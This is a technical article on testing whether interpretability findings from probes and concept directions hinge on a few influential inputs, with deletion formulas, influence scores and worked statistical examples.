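# Testing whether neural network interpretability findings depend on a few influential inputs

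## Which data an interpretability finding depends on

Neural network interpretability is the study of which information a trained network's internal states carry and which parts of an input or of the network matter for a given result. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which training sets through repeated small corrections on example data. Researchers cannot understand a network by reading its parameters, so they run it on chosen inputs, record its internal states and condense the records into a finding, meaning a conclusion about the network together with the number or ranking that supports it. For example, "Layer 12 encodes sentiment" is a finding if an accuracy figure supports it.

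A finding comes from a finite set of inputs and may depend on very few of them, which the headline number doesn't show. Statisticians faced this problem in regression and proposed so many measures of a single observation's influence that Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, set out to sort them. They concluded that three measures and some graphs were enough. Interpretability researchers have been slower to take up the question. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that researchers who identify the components behind a network's behaviour seldom report how uncertain the result is.

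### Activations, probes, concept directions and feature attributions

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and researchers often record activations there. The activations for an input x can be treated as a vector h(x), a point in a space with one dimension per number. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but the following invented example uses two. Layer 12 produces (2, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 6) for three short positive film reviews, and (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, −1) for three short negative ones.

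A probe is a small classifier or regression that an analyst fits to a frozen network's activations to test whether they carry a given property. "Frozen" means that the network's own parameters no longer change. For the six reviews, the rule "positive if the two numbers add up to more than 1" is a probe, and it classifies all six correctly. For a real case, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, cite probes that predict whether a hidden trigger is active in a language model with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random triggered case above a random untriggered one.)

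A probe's score means little alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing it with a floor, the score achievable from simple properties of the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. For the same reason, many findings are comparisons between two scores. The quantity of interest is the number whose sign, size or order decides the finding, such as the accuracy gap between a probe on layer 12 and one on layer 8.

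A concept direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a property. They get it from a probe's weights or from the difference between two class means. The positive reviews above have the mean (2, 2) and the negative ones (0, 0), so the direction for positive sentiment is (2, 2). To score a new review, the analyst scales the direction to length one and projects the review's activations onto it. A review with activations (2, −2) scores 0. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this method to a robot-control model, using the difference between the mean activations for failed and successful episodes.

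Feature attribution scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Suppose a sentiment model rates "The film was not bad" as positive with probability 0.70, but with probability 0.10 when "not" is deleted. A crude attribution method subtracts the second probability from the first and gives "not" a score of 0.60. If the analyst had instead replaced "not" with "really" and got 0.05, the score would have been 0.65, so the score depends on how the analyst removes the word. A "feature" here is a part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, but Barez and colleagues, like many who study network internals, use the same word for a structure in activation space.

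### Findings as functions of weighted data

To ask how far a finding depends on each input, it is convenient to give every input a weight. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, do this for studies in economics: weight 1 keeps a data point, weight 0 drops it, and the original analysis is the one in which all weights are 1. The concept direction becomes

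$$d(w) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{pos}} w_i\, h(x_i)}{\sum_{i \in \text{pos}} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{neg}} w_i\, h(x_i)}{\sum_{i \in \text{neg}} w_i}.$$

Setting the weight of the review at (1, 6) to 0 moves the positive mean to (2.5, 0). This turns the direction by 45 degrees, and the new review at (2, −2) now scores 2 instead of 0. Dropping the review at (2, 0) instead, which also removes one input out of six, turns the direction by only about 11 degrees. The formula also allows weights between 0 and 1, so an analyst can differentiate with respect to them and compute influence scores without refitting.

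Most findings draw on more than one collection of data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's performance as a function of four things: the probe, the network, the data that trained the network, and the data for the probe. It pays to split the last of these, since fitting a probe and scoring it are different steps. With f for the network, g for the probe and φ for the quantity of interest,

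$$\phi = \text{Perf}\big(\hat g(w^{\text{an}}, \hat f),\ \hat f,\ w^{\text{ev}}\big), \qquad \hat f = \hat f(w^{\text{tr}}).$$

The three sets of weights belong to the training set, the analysis set and the evaluation set. Attribution methods also use a reference set and the input being explained.

| Where data enter | Role | Work after dropping one input |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Data that fixed the network's own parameters | Train a new network, then repeat the whole analysis on it |
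| Analysis set | Inputs for fitting a probe, or for averaging scores | Refit the probe or recompute the average; the network stays as it is |
| Evaluation set | Held-out inputs for scoring a fitted probe | Recompute the score; no refit |
| Reference set | Inputs that stand for "feature absent", also called background or baseline data | Recompute the attribution; no refit |
| Explained input | The single input that the attribution is about | Nothing to drop, as the finding would lose its subject; the analyst can only alter it |

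An analyst with stored activations can refit a linear probe thousands of times on an ordinary computer, but almost no one has the compute to retrain a language model with one document removed from its training set. Retraining also changes the activations of every input, so the stored ones cannot be reused. Much of the work on training data therefore relies on approximations to retraining.

Even when refitting takes little compute, it has to repeat every step that used the dropped input, including data preparation. The logistic probe in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* standardises the activations using statistics from the fitting data and caps the ratio between the classes. Removing one input slightly changes how all the others are standardised, and it may change how many examples of the other class the cap allows. Refitting only the weights therefore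 tests only part of the pipeline.

The statement "this input mattered" is incomplete until we know where the input entered. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), a study based on interviews with organisations that use explainability methods, lists "which feature of this input was most important" and "which training point was most important" as two ways to explain the same prediction. An analyst answers the first question by varying the input being explained while keeping the network fixed. The second question concerns the weights given to the training points.

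### Four questions about stability

People often call a finding "robust" without saying what it is robust to. The word can cover at least four different questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Sampling variance is how much the quantity of interest would move if the analyst drew a new sample of the same size from the same source. Analysts usually estimate it with the bootstrap, in which they draw inputs from the existing set with replacement, repeat the analysis, and look at the spread of the results. In the weighted notation, each input's weight becomes a count (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the counts add up to the sample size. Méloux and colleagues rerun their full procedure on 100 such resamples. A simpler check is to enlarge the sample. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies whether a language model's written reasoning affects its answers, enlarged the sample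 for its probes from 2,000 to 5,000 examples and found that accuracies stayed within 3 percentage points.

In worst-case removal, the analyst looks for the small set of inputs whose removal moves the quantity of interest furthest. Removed inputs get a weight of 0 and the rest get a weight of 1, and at most a stated share may be removed. Broderick and colleagues give an example from a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Without one particular household it was +0.4. Without 15 households it was 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. Because the original estimate was not significant, the sign change from removing one household is less serious than it seems, but the result of removing 15 is harder to dismiss.

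Another test is to keep every input but change one slightly, by rewording a prompt or adding faint noise to an image, without changing any weights. This is the natural test for feature attributions, since the input being explained cannot be left out, but it also applies to prompts in an analysis set.

To test whether a probe still works on a different kind of data, such as other topics, longer texts or another task, analysts usually freeze it and score it on the new data. Results vary a good deal. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. Linear probes predict well when they are fitted and scored on the same distribution, but much less well when the fitting data come from a different task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long contexts and conversations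 of several turns. By contrast, *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a frozen probe for detecting when a language model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. The probe keeps its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models under each of three shifts in the data, and on five of the six when two shifts are combined.

A score can fall under a new distribution even when the network represents the property as well as before. In Garg's experiments on networks that had to infer a hidden variable, prediction error rose 12 to 15 times under a shift because the new data contained less information to recover, but the probes recovered a similar share of the range between floor and ceiling.

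A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. In an invented example, an analyst scores the layer 12 and layer 8 probes on the same 1,000 held-out reviews. The probes are both right or both wrong on 984 of them. Only the layer 12 probe is right on 14, and only the layer 8 probe is right on 2, so layer 12 leads by 1.2 percentage points. Holding the two fitted probes fixed, the standard error of the gap is about 0.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.0 and excludes zero. The finding therefore holds by the usual standard for sampling variance. But if the analyst drops 13 of the 14 reviews that favour layer 12, layer 8 leads by one review out of 987, so removing 1.3% of the evaluation set reverses the sign of the gap.

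Which verdict should count depends on the claim. Thirteen reviews dropped at random would include on average about 0.2 of the decisive ones, so accidental loss of data is no threat here. But if the decisive 14 all turn out to be, say, reviews of horror films, then "layer 12 carries sentiment better than layer 8" is a claim about horror films. Broderick and colleagues recommend roughly this reading. They would not discard a result that a few data points can overturn, but they would trust it less for populations that differ somewhat from the sample. Their examples include estimates from a trial of Medicaid in Oregon that change sign when less than 1% of the data is removed.

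A finding can also pass a data-removal test when it is too uncertain to generalise. If 3 of 50 reviews favour layer 12 and 1 favours layer 8, the gap and its standard error are both 4 percentage points, so the finding is not reliable evidence about reviews in general. It still passes a test that allows the removal of 1% of the data, because 1% of 50 is less than one review and nothing gets removed.

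### Influential, outlying and mislabelled inputs

When a few inputs decide a finding, sometimes something is wrong with them, but not always. Being influential, being an outlier and being mislabelled are three separate properties. An input is influential if removing it noticeably changes the quantity of interest, an outlier if its label or response departs from the pattern of the rest, and mislabelled if its recorded label is false.

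Penn State's *Influential Points*, a lesson from a statistics course, uses four small data sets to distinguish influential points from outliers. In one, a point lies far off the trend but near the middle of the horizontal range. The fitted slope is 5.04 with it and 5.12 without it, so this outlier has little influence. In another, a point lies far to the right but follows the trend. It has high leverage, meaning that its position lets it pull the fitted line strongly towards itself, but because it follows the trend, including it only changes the slope from 5.12 to 4.93. In a third, a point is both far out and off the trend, and including it lowers the slope to 3.32.

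Whether a data point is influential also depends on which quantity the finding is based on. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Example* adds an outlier to 19 well-behaved points. The slope of the fitted line changes modestly, from 0.611 to 0.693, but the share of variance the line explains falls from 89% to 54%.

An influential set doesn't need to contain outliers. Broderick and colleagues simulated data with no gross errors and fitted the correct regression model to it. For the noisier data sets, their method still predicted that dropping under 1% of the 5,000 points would reverse the sign of the estimate. The 14 decisive reviews above may be just as ordinary, each a slightly difficult case that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong.

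Whether an input is an outlier is a separate question from whether its label is correct. Suppose the activations of a sarcastic review, "Great, another sequel", lie among those of positive reviews. If the annotator correctly marks it as negative, it is an outlier. If the annotator misses the sarcasm and marks it as positive, it fits the pattern despite its false label. A false label can also be harmless. When both probes give the same answer on a review, correcting its label changes both accuracies equally, so the gap between layers stays the same.

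*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) provides an example of the opposite case, inputs with large influence and defensible labels. Its pilot measured a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts as 0.375, which was far too high. Of 24 replies that the classifier had flagged as refusals, 23 contained "I'm sorry", for example in an apology that the user had supplied no passage to summarise. The software that loaded the prompts had left out the passages, so the model's replies were correct, and the label "refusal" was arguably correct too. Repairing the prompts reduced the rate to 0.05. A search for wrong labels would have missed the fault. However, this was a sizeable group of inputs rather than one or two, and the counts come from pilot records that are not public.

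Some probing data sets include influential inputs on purpose. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) argues that a data set for a probe should collect specific test cases that cover a network's corner cases, much as software engineers write tests for unusual conditions. A review that separates layer 12 from layer 8 may be the kind of input the data set was meant to include, and deleting it to get a more stable number would remove evidence that the layers differ.

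## Leaving inputs out and estimating again

The most direct way to find out whether a finding depends on an input is to remove the input, repeat the analysis and compare the new result with the old one. For a few common kinds of finding, a short formula gives the exact new result, so the analyst doesn't have to repeat the analysis.

### Means and gaps between means

Let n numbers have the mean m. Their total is nm, so without x_i the mean is (nm − x_i)/(n − 1), and the removal shifts it by

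$$m_{-i} - m = \frac{m - x_i}{n-1}.$$

The formula also holds for vectors, so it gives the new class mean after removing any single input, and therefore the new concept direction. Removing a group of k inputs with mean m_S shifts the class mean by k(m − m_S)/(n − k).

In an invented example, an analyst projects 50 new positive inputs onto an existing concept direction. Of these, 48 project at −0.1 and two at 4. The analyst treats the mean of the other class as fixed at 0. The positive mean is 3.2/50 = 0.064, so the analyst finds that positive inputs score higher along the direction. Removing one of the two high inputs changes the gap between the class means to −0.016, and removing both changes it to −0.1. Removing any one of the other 48 raises the gap slightly, to 0.067. The gap is therefore positive only because of two inputs, while 96% of the positive inputs lie below the mean of the other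 class. If the analyst had also used these 50 inputs to compute the direction, they would have to recompute it after each removal.

### What the different procedures are for

Several procedures leave inputs out and estimate again, and they are easy to confuse because the computations look alike.

| Procedure | What the analyst does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Removes each input in turn | Does any single input decide the finding? |
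| Leave-group-out | Removes all inputs of a known group together | Does one template, topic or source decide it? |
| Jackknife | Converts the spread of the leave-one-out results into a standard error | How much would the estimate vary between samples? |
| K-fold cross-validation | Splits the data into K parts, fits on all but one and predicts that one, K times | How well does a fitted probe predict new inputs? |
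| Bootstrap | Redraws whole data sets with replacement | How much would the estimate vary between samples, and in what pattern? |

The jackknife needs a correction factor because two leave-one-out estimates share nearly all their data and so differ far less than two estimates from fresh samples would. With φ₋ᵢ for the quantity of interest without input i and φ̄ for the average of these values,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{jack}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i \left(\phi_{-i} - \bar\phi\right)^2}.$$

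For a mean, this is the ordinary standard error. In the example it is 0.115, nearly twice the gap. The bootstrap leads to the same conclusion. A resample has a positive gap only if it contains the high inputs at least twice in total, and about 40% of resamples don't. In this example, the analyst could therefore also have seen the problem from the usual checks of sampling variance.

Cross-validation would probably not have revealed that the sign of the gap depends on a single input. Suppose the analyst splits the 50 inputs at random into five parts of ten and recomputes the gap with each part left out. With a probability of about 82%, the two high inputs land in different parts. Two of the five gaps are then 0.0025 and three are 0.105. All five are positive, even though removing just one high input makes the gap negative, because removing nine ordinary inputs along with it brings the gap back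 to just above zero. Stable results across folds are therefore weak evidence that no single input matters. Cross-validation is meant for estimating predictive accuracy, which it does well when the inputs are independent.

### Ridge regression probes

Many probes are ridge regressions. From here on, x_i stands for the activations of input i and y_i for its label, coded as a number. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖β‖², which keeps the coefficients small and makes the solution unique even when the activations have more dimensions than there are inputs. With the activations as the rows of a matrix X,

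$$\hat\beta = A^{-1}X'y, \qquad A = X'X + \lambda I.$$

The effect of leaving out input i depends on its residual, e_i = y_i − x_i'β̂, which is the full fit's error on that input, and its leverage, h_i = x_i'A⁻¹x_i.

The coefficients without input i, written β̂₋ᵢ, solve the same equations with the contribution of i taken out, so (A − x_i x_i')β̂₋ᵢ = X'y − x_i y_i. Moving one term to the right and multiplying by A⁻¹ gives β̂₋ᵢ = β̂ − A⁻¹x_i r, where r = y_i − x_i'β̂₋ᵢ is the error that the new fit makes on the removed input. To find r, multiply by x_i' and subtract both sides from y_i. The result is r = e_i + h_i r, or r = e_i/(1 − h_i). Hence

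$$\hat\beta_{-i} - \hat\beta = -\frac{A^{-1}x_i\, e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The derivation is exact. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves the same result with a formula for updating matrix inverses and adds that h_i is below 1 for every input whenever λ is positive, so the division is always possible. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) explains the result differently. If the analyst put the removed input back with the label that the new fit predicts for it, the fit would not change, so removing an input has the same effect as replacing its label with that prediction.

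An invented probe that reads one activation and has no intercept illustrates the formula. Two inputs labelled 1 have activation 1, two labelled −1 have activation −1, and a fifth, also labelled −1, has activation 4. With λ = 5, A is 25 and X'y is 0, so the coefficient is 0 and the activation appears unrelated to the label. All five residuals have size 1, so the fifth input doesn't stand out by its error. But its leverage is 16/25 = 0.64, against 0.04 for each of the others. Without it, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.16/0.36 = 0.444, which matches the 4/9 from refitting the probe to the other four inputs. Removing any one of the others instead moves the coefficient by only about 0.04.

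Exact deletion differs from an influence score in dividing by 1 − h_i. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives the influence score for least squares (ridge regression with λ = 0) as a leverage-like term times the residual, without this division. In the example, the corresponding ridge score predicts a change of 0.16, but the real change is 0.444. The score and the real change hardly differ for inputs with low leverage.

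The error r = e_i/(1 − h_i) is the leave-one-out prediction error. A single fit gives all n of these errors, so leave-one-out cross-validation needs no refitting. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes them as a better measure of performance than ordinary residuals because they mimic predicting a future observation. In the example, the fifth input has a residual of 1 and a leave-one-out error of 2.78.

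Language model activations often have more dimensions than the analysis set has inputs, in which case it takes less computation to work with K = XX', the n × n matrix of inner products between inputs. *Ridge Regularization* gives the leave-one-out error for input i as the i-th entry of (K + λI)⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (K + λI)⁻¹. This version still works when λ shrinks to zero and the probe fits every label perfectly, a case in which the first version would divide zero by zero.

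The formula is exact only for the removal it describes, and real pipelines can depart from it in several ways:

- It assumes that the total penalty stays the same. Some software applies λ to the average loss, so that the total penalty is nλ and falls to (n − 1)λ after a removal. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026), which deals with deleting data from models in materials science, gives the correction: compute A and the starting coefficients with (n − 1)λ, then apply the formula.
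- Most probes have an intercept without a penalty. If the analyst centres the data first, 1/n has to be added to each leverage, as Liland, Skogholt and Indahl (2022), in *A new formula for faster computation of the k-fold cross-validation*, show.
- Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation, and a single input can change that choice, which is the subject of *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019). The formula gives the effect at a fixed λ and misses this second route.

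The formula also doesn't account for how leaving out an input changes data preparation, such as standardisation, so it is prudent to refit the whole pipeline with the few inputs it ranks highest left out.

### Leverage and Cook's distance

Leverage depends only on the activations and the penalty λ, not on the labels, so an analyst can compute a layer's leverages once and reuse them for every property probed on the same inputs with the same λ. *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, explains that in least squares with an intercept and p predictors, the leverages add up to p + 1, so the average over n inputs is (p + 1)/n. An input gains leverage as its activations move away from the mean, and it gains more if they move in a direction in which the other inputs vary little. An input can therefore have high leverage without being unusually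 far from the mean.

Cook's distance combines leverage and residual into one number per input. It is the squared length of the change in all n fitted values when input i goes, divided by the number of coefficients and the estimated noise variance σ̂². Putting the deletion formula into this definition gives, for least squares,

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert \hat y - \hat y_{-i}\rVert^2}{(p+1)\,\hat\sigma^2} = \frac{e_i^2}{(p+1)\,\hat\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

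With a ridge penalty the definition still makes sense, but the right-hand side no longer simplifies so neatly, because X'X and A differ.

An example from Carnegie Mellon University applies Cook's distance to a regression of economic mobility in American communities on the share of workers with short commutes. The ten largest Cook's distances belong to seven communities in the Dakotas and three in Alaska (Kotzebue, Nome and Bethel). Kotzebue and Bethel are on the list because 86% to 91% of their workers have short commutes, far above the average, which gives them high leverage even though their residuals are not among the ten largest.

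Cook's distance can be the wrong summary for an interpretability finding because it measures the change in all the fitted values, while a finding usually depends on one number. Removing an input may shift many predictions slightly without changing the sign of the relevant coefficient, or it may change the sign while barely shifting the predictions. The deletion formula gives the change in every coefficient, so the analyst can compute the change in the quantity of interest directly and check whether its sign or order changes. This also avoids having to choose a somewhat arbitrary threshold for Cook's distance.

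### Logistic regression probes

Logistic regression, the other common kind of probe, predicts a probability p_i that input i has the property. It has no exact shortcut, because each input's contribution to the curvature of the loss depends on its predicted probability, and all the probabilities change when the coefficients change. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, warned that logistic fits are extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme inputs. He proposed measures of this sensitivity that can be calculated from the ordinary output of the fit with almost no extra computation.

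The idea is to start at the full fit, take input i out of the loss, and make a single Newton step towards the new optimum. A Newton step replaces the loss with the parabola that matches its slope and curvature at the current point, then jumps to the bottom of that parabola. With labels 0 and 1, this gives

$$\hat\beta_{-i} \approx \hat\beta - \frac{A^{-1}x_i\,(y_i - p_i)}{1-h_i}, \qquad A = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,x_jx_j' + \lambda I, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i'A^{-1}x_i.$$

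*The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, gives the version without a penalty. *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions* (2018) derives it for smooth penalties in general. Probes usually need the penalty because a linear rule can nearly always separate the two classes perfectly when activations have more dimensions than there are inputs. Without a penalty, the coefficients would then grow without limit.

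For squared error, the loss is a parabola, so one step lands exactly on the new optimum and the formula reduces to the ridge result. For logistic loss, the step tends to fall short when the change is large. The five inputs from the ridge example show this when their negative labels are changed to 0. The full-data coefficient is again 0. With λ = 1, the one-step estimate after removing the fifth input is 1.00 and an exact refit gives 1.04. With λ = 0.1, the estimate is 1.82 and the refit gives 2.65. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, one-step estimates are usually accurate for small changes and too small for large ones, but influential inputs still stand out clearly. Breheny also cautions, in lecture notes on regression, that the approximation may be far off for a point with very large influence. The ranking of inputs is therefore more trustworthy than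 the estimated sizes of the changes, and an exact refit for the top few inputs takes little time.

*A scalable estimate of the extra-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out* (2018) shows theoretically that one step estimates the average leave-one-out error well even when the numbers of inputs and dimensions are both large. The guarantee requires a smooth loss and a smooth penalty. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (2026) needs further analysis to handle penalties with kinks, the kind that set some coefficients exactly to zero. But the estimated average can be accurate even if the estimate for one input is far off, and the finding may depend on that input.

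Logistic leverage can also miss unusual inputs when the probe is confident, because the factor p_i(1 − p_i) is then close to zero. SAS therefore advises against reading leverage as distance from the rest of the data when the predicted probability is below about 0.1 or above 0.9. A good probe is confident about most of its inputs, including unusual ones.

### Dropping evaluation inputs

Dropping an evaluation input doesn't require refitting the probe, so we can always compute its effect exactly. Accuracy is a mean of zeros and ones, so the formula for means applies. The formula also applies to AUROC, which is the mean of a_i over the positive inputs, where a_i is the share of negative inputs that the probe ranks below positive input i. Removing positive input i shifts AUROC by (AUROC − a_i)/(n_pos − 1), where n_pos is the number of positive inputs.

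As in the comparison of layers 12 and 8, only the inputs on which exactly one probe is right affect which layer ranks higher. Suppose that out of 10,000 inputs, only the layer A probe is right on 400 and only the layer B probe is right on 300. Layer A then leads by 100 inputs, or one percentage point. Removing an input reduces the lead by at most one, so 100 removals produce at best a tie. Removing any 101 of the 400 reverses the ranking, with layer B ahead by 300 to 299.

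By the usual statistical standard, the lead of layer A is solid. A paired test asks how often a lead this large would arise if each of the 700 disagreements were equally likely to favour either layer. It gives

$$z = \frac{400-300}{\sqrt{400+300}} \approx 3.8,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00016. In a bootstrap, layer B would come out ahead in fewer than one resample in 10,000.

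More data of the same kind would not make the result depend on a larger share of the inputs. With 100,000 inputs in the same proportions, z rises to about 12, but removing 1,001 inputs, still about 1%, reverses the order. The z value grows with the square root of the sample size, while the share of inputs needed for a reversal approaches the size of the gap. With enough inputs, a one-point lead can therefore reach any level of statistical significance and still depend on 1% of them. Huang and colleagues stress that p-values and confidence intervals assume independent draws from the population that the conclusion is about, which cannot be taken for granted in most real studies.

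### Prompts that belong together

The assumption of independence often fails within the data set too. Interpretability researchers often build prompts from templates, filling "The city of ___ is in ___" with many names, or in contrast pairs, two prompts that differ only in the property under study. Removing one prompt from a template leaves its near-copies in place, so the fit barely changes. The three Alaskan towns in the mobility data are a naturally occurring cluster of this kind.

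Liland and colleagues prove an exact formula for removing a whole group S. With H = XA⁻¹X', whose diagonal holds the leverages, the prediction errors on the group after its removal are

$$r_S = (I - H_{SS})^{-1} e_S,$$

and the coefficients change by −A⁻¹X_S'r_S. The computation needs the inverse of a matrix only as large as the group. To see how much grouping can matter, suppose a template has produced 20 prompts with identical activations and labels, each with leverage 0.04. Removing one of them multiplies its error by 1/0.96, or about 1.04. Removing all 20 multiplies the error by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and the coefficients move 96 times as far as they do after the single removal. A leave-one-out check would have passed this data set without complaint.

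The analyst has to choose the groups in advance, using knowledge of how the prompts were produced. There are far too many possible groups to try them all (Carnegie Mellon University). Methods for finding the worst small set without such knowledge are a separate subject.

The two prompts in a contrast pair also need to be removed together because their shared content cancels in a difference between class means. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", whatever the activations encode about Paris appears in both means and drops out. If only one prompt is removed, the other's content no longer cancels, and part of the measured change comes from Paris rather than from negation or truth.

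Splitting pairs between the fitting data and the evaluation data damages results more visibly. An informal experiment with the language model LLaMA-2-13B, which included a control network with shuffled parameters, used 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones. The experimenter put a random 80% of each set into the fitting data. Some logistic probes then scored below 50% on a question with two possible answers, although a probe that has learned nothing should score about 50%.

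The likely cause is that the two parts of a random split are not independent, since whatever goes into one is missing from the other. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If five true and three false ones land in the fitting data, a probe with no better signal learns that India means "true" and gets the two remaining statements wrong, since both are false. If three true and five false ones land there, it learns the opposite and is again wrong on both. Negated pairs make this worse because, when statements and their negations are split independently, about 80% of the evaluation statements have their negation, with the opposite label, in the fitting data. In the extreme case, leave-one-out with 50 true and 50 false statements, a probe that always predicts the more common label in its fitting data scores 0%, because removing a statement leaves the opposite label in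 the majority.

Keeping related prompts on the same side of every split fixes this problem. If both members of a pair are in the evaluation set, a probe that detects only the city gets one right and one wrong, so its accuracy returns to the expected 50%. Drawing the training and evaluation sets with replacement from the full data also removes the dependence, but the same statement can then appear in both, and the probe may score well by memorising it. In a bootstrap, the analyst should split the data first and then resample whole templates or pairs within each part.

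Grouping inputs can also change the result of a significance test. Suppose the 10,000 evaluation inputs above came from 500 templates with 20 prompts each, and each probe was either right on every prompt from a template or wrong on every one. The 400 inputs that favour layer A then come from 20 templates, and the 300 that favour layer B come from 15. The paired test on templates gives z = 5/√35, or about 0.85, compared with 3.8 for the test on single prompts. Removing six of the templates that favour layer A puts layer B ahead.

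## Finding the small set of inputs that matters most

An analyst who knows how the prompts were produced can remove whole templates or pairs. But the inputs that a finding depends on often have no known connection to each other. The analyst then has to search for the most influential set, which is the set of inputs, no larger than a stated share of the data, whose removal changes the quantity of interest most.

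For some quantities the search is easy. The k numbers whose removal lowers a mean the most are the k largest, and the accuracy gap between two fixed probes shrinks fastest when the analyst removes inputs that only the leading probe gets right. But when the analyst has to refit a probe, the effect of removing one input depends on which others are already gone, so the only way to be certain of finding the set that changes the result most is to try every combination. There are about 1.05 billion ways to choose 4 inputs out of 400, and Broderick and colleagues calculate that trying them all would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, estimate that testing the removal of every set of 5 cells from a 1,000-cell study of gene activity would take more than 15 million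 years at one minute per run. An exact deletion formula makes each run faster but doesn't reduce the number of combinations, and there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 inputs out of 1,000.

### One fit, one sort and one re-run

Broderick and colleagues replace this search with an approximation that they call the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. Suppose the quantity of interest φ is positive and the finding fails if φ drops below zero. The procedure has five steps:

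1. Treat φ as a function of the N input weights, which are all 1 in the original analysis.
2. Compute the influence score of each input, ψ_i = ∂φ/∂w_i, at these weights.
3. Replace φ with its first-order expansion, φ(w) ≈ φ̂ + Σ(w_i − 1)ψ_i, where φ̂ is the original value. Removing input i lowers the approximate φ by ψ_i, and removing a set lowers it by the sum of the set's scores.
4. Sort the scores. The worst set of at most k inputs consists of the k largest scores, leaving out any that are negative.
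5. Remove this set and repeat the whole analysis once.

The third step saves computation because the inputs no longer interact in the expansion, so the analyst can sort their scores instead of checking a billion combinations. The sorted list also gives an estimate of the perturbation-inducing proportion, the smallest share of the data whose removal produces a stated change. The analyst adds up scores from the top until the sum exceeds φ̂, then divides the number of inputs used by N. If even the sum of all the positive scores falls short, no small set appears to be enough to make φ negative. Removing a large set still might, since the approximation is not reliable for large removals.

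If φ is negative in the re-run, the finding is fragile, because a set of that size reverses it, however crude the approximation used to find the set. If φ stays positive, the finding may still be fragile, because the approximation can miss another set of the same size that reverses it. This can happen because the influences of single inputs do not simply add up.

The approximation is usually good for small removals. Broderick and colleagues prove that, for smooth estimators, its error is at most a constant times α, the share of the data removed, while the change itself is at most a constant times √α. When α is 0.01, √α is 0.1. Broderick and colleagues don't expect the constants to be useful in practice, so the empirical checks matter more. In a simulated regression with 5,000 points, the approximation was very close for removals below 2.5%. In their economic applications, rerunning the analysis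 without the selected points nearly always produced the predicted change.

### The influence score for a logistic probe

To apply the method to a probe, the analyst needs a formula for ψ_i. For a logistic probe with a ridge penalty, the weighted loss is

$$L(\beta, w) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\beta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2, \qquad \ell_i = -y_i\log p_i - (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i),$$

where y_i is 0 or 1 and p_i is the predicted probability. The gradient of ℓ_i is (p_i − y_i)x_i, so the fitted coefficients satisfy

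$$\sum_j w_j\,(p_j - y_j)\,x_j + \lambda\hat\beta(w) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every choice of weights, so its derivative with respect to w_i must also be zero. The weight appears in two places, directly in front of the i-th term and indirectly through the coefficients, which determine all the probabilities. At w = 1, the derivative is

$$(p_i - y_i)\,x_i + H\,\frac{\partial\hat\beta}{\partial w_i} = 0, \qquad H = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,x_jx_j' + \lambda I.$$

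H is the Hessian of the probe's loss, the same matrix that appeared as A in the one-step deletion formula. Solving for ∂β̂/∂w_i and applying the chain rule gives

$$\psi_i = -\nabla\phi'\,H^{-1}(p_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

The computation takes little time even for large data sets. The analyst solves Hv = ∇φ once for the vector v, and each score is then (y_i − p_i)v'x_i. An input that the probe classifies correctly and with near certainty has a score close to zero. A high score requires both a large error and activations with a large component along v.

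We can quickly check the score on the invented five-input probe from the previous section, with labels of 0 and 1 and λ = 1. Its coefficient is 0, every p_i is 0.5, and H is 6. If φ is the coefficient, the fifth input, with activation 4 and label 0, has a score of −(1/6)(0.5)(4) = −0.33, and each of the other four has a score of +0.08. The fifth input clearly stands out, but removing it raises the coefficient by 1.04, well above the predicted 0.33, because the score ignores the input's high leverage.

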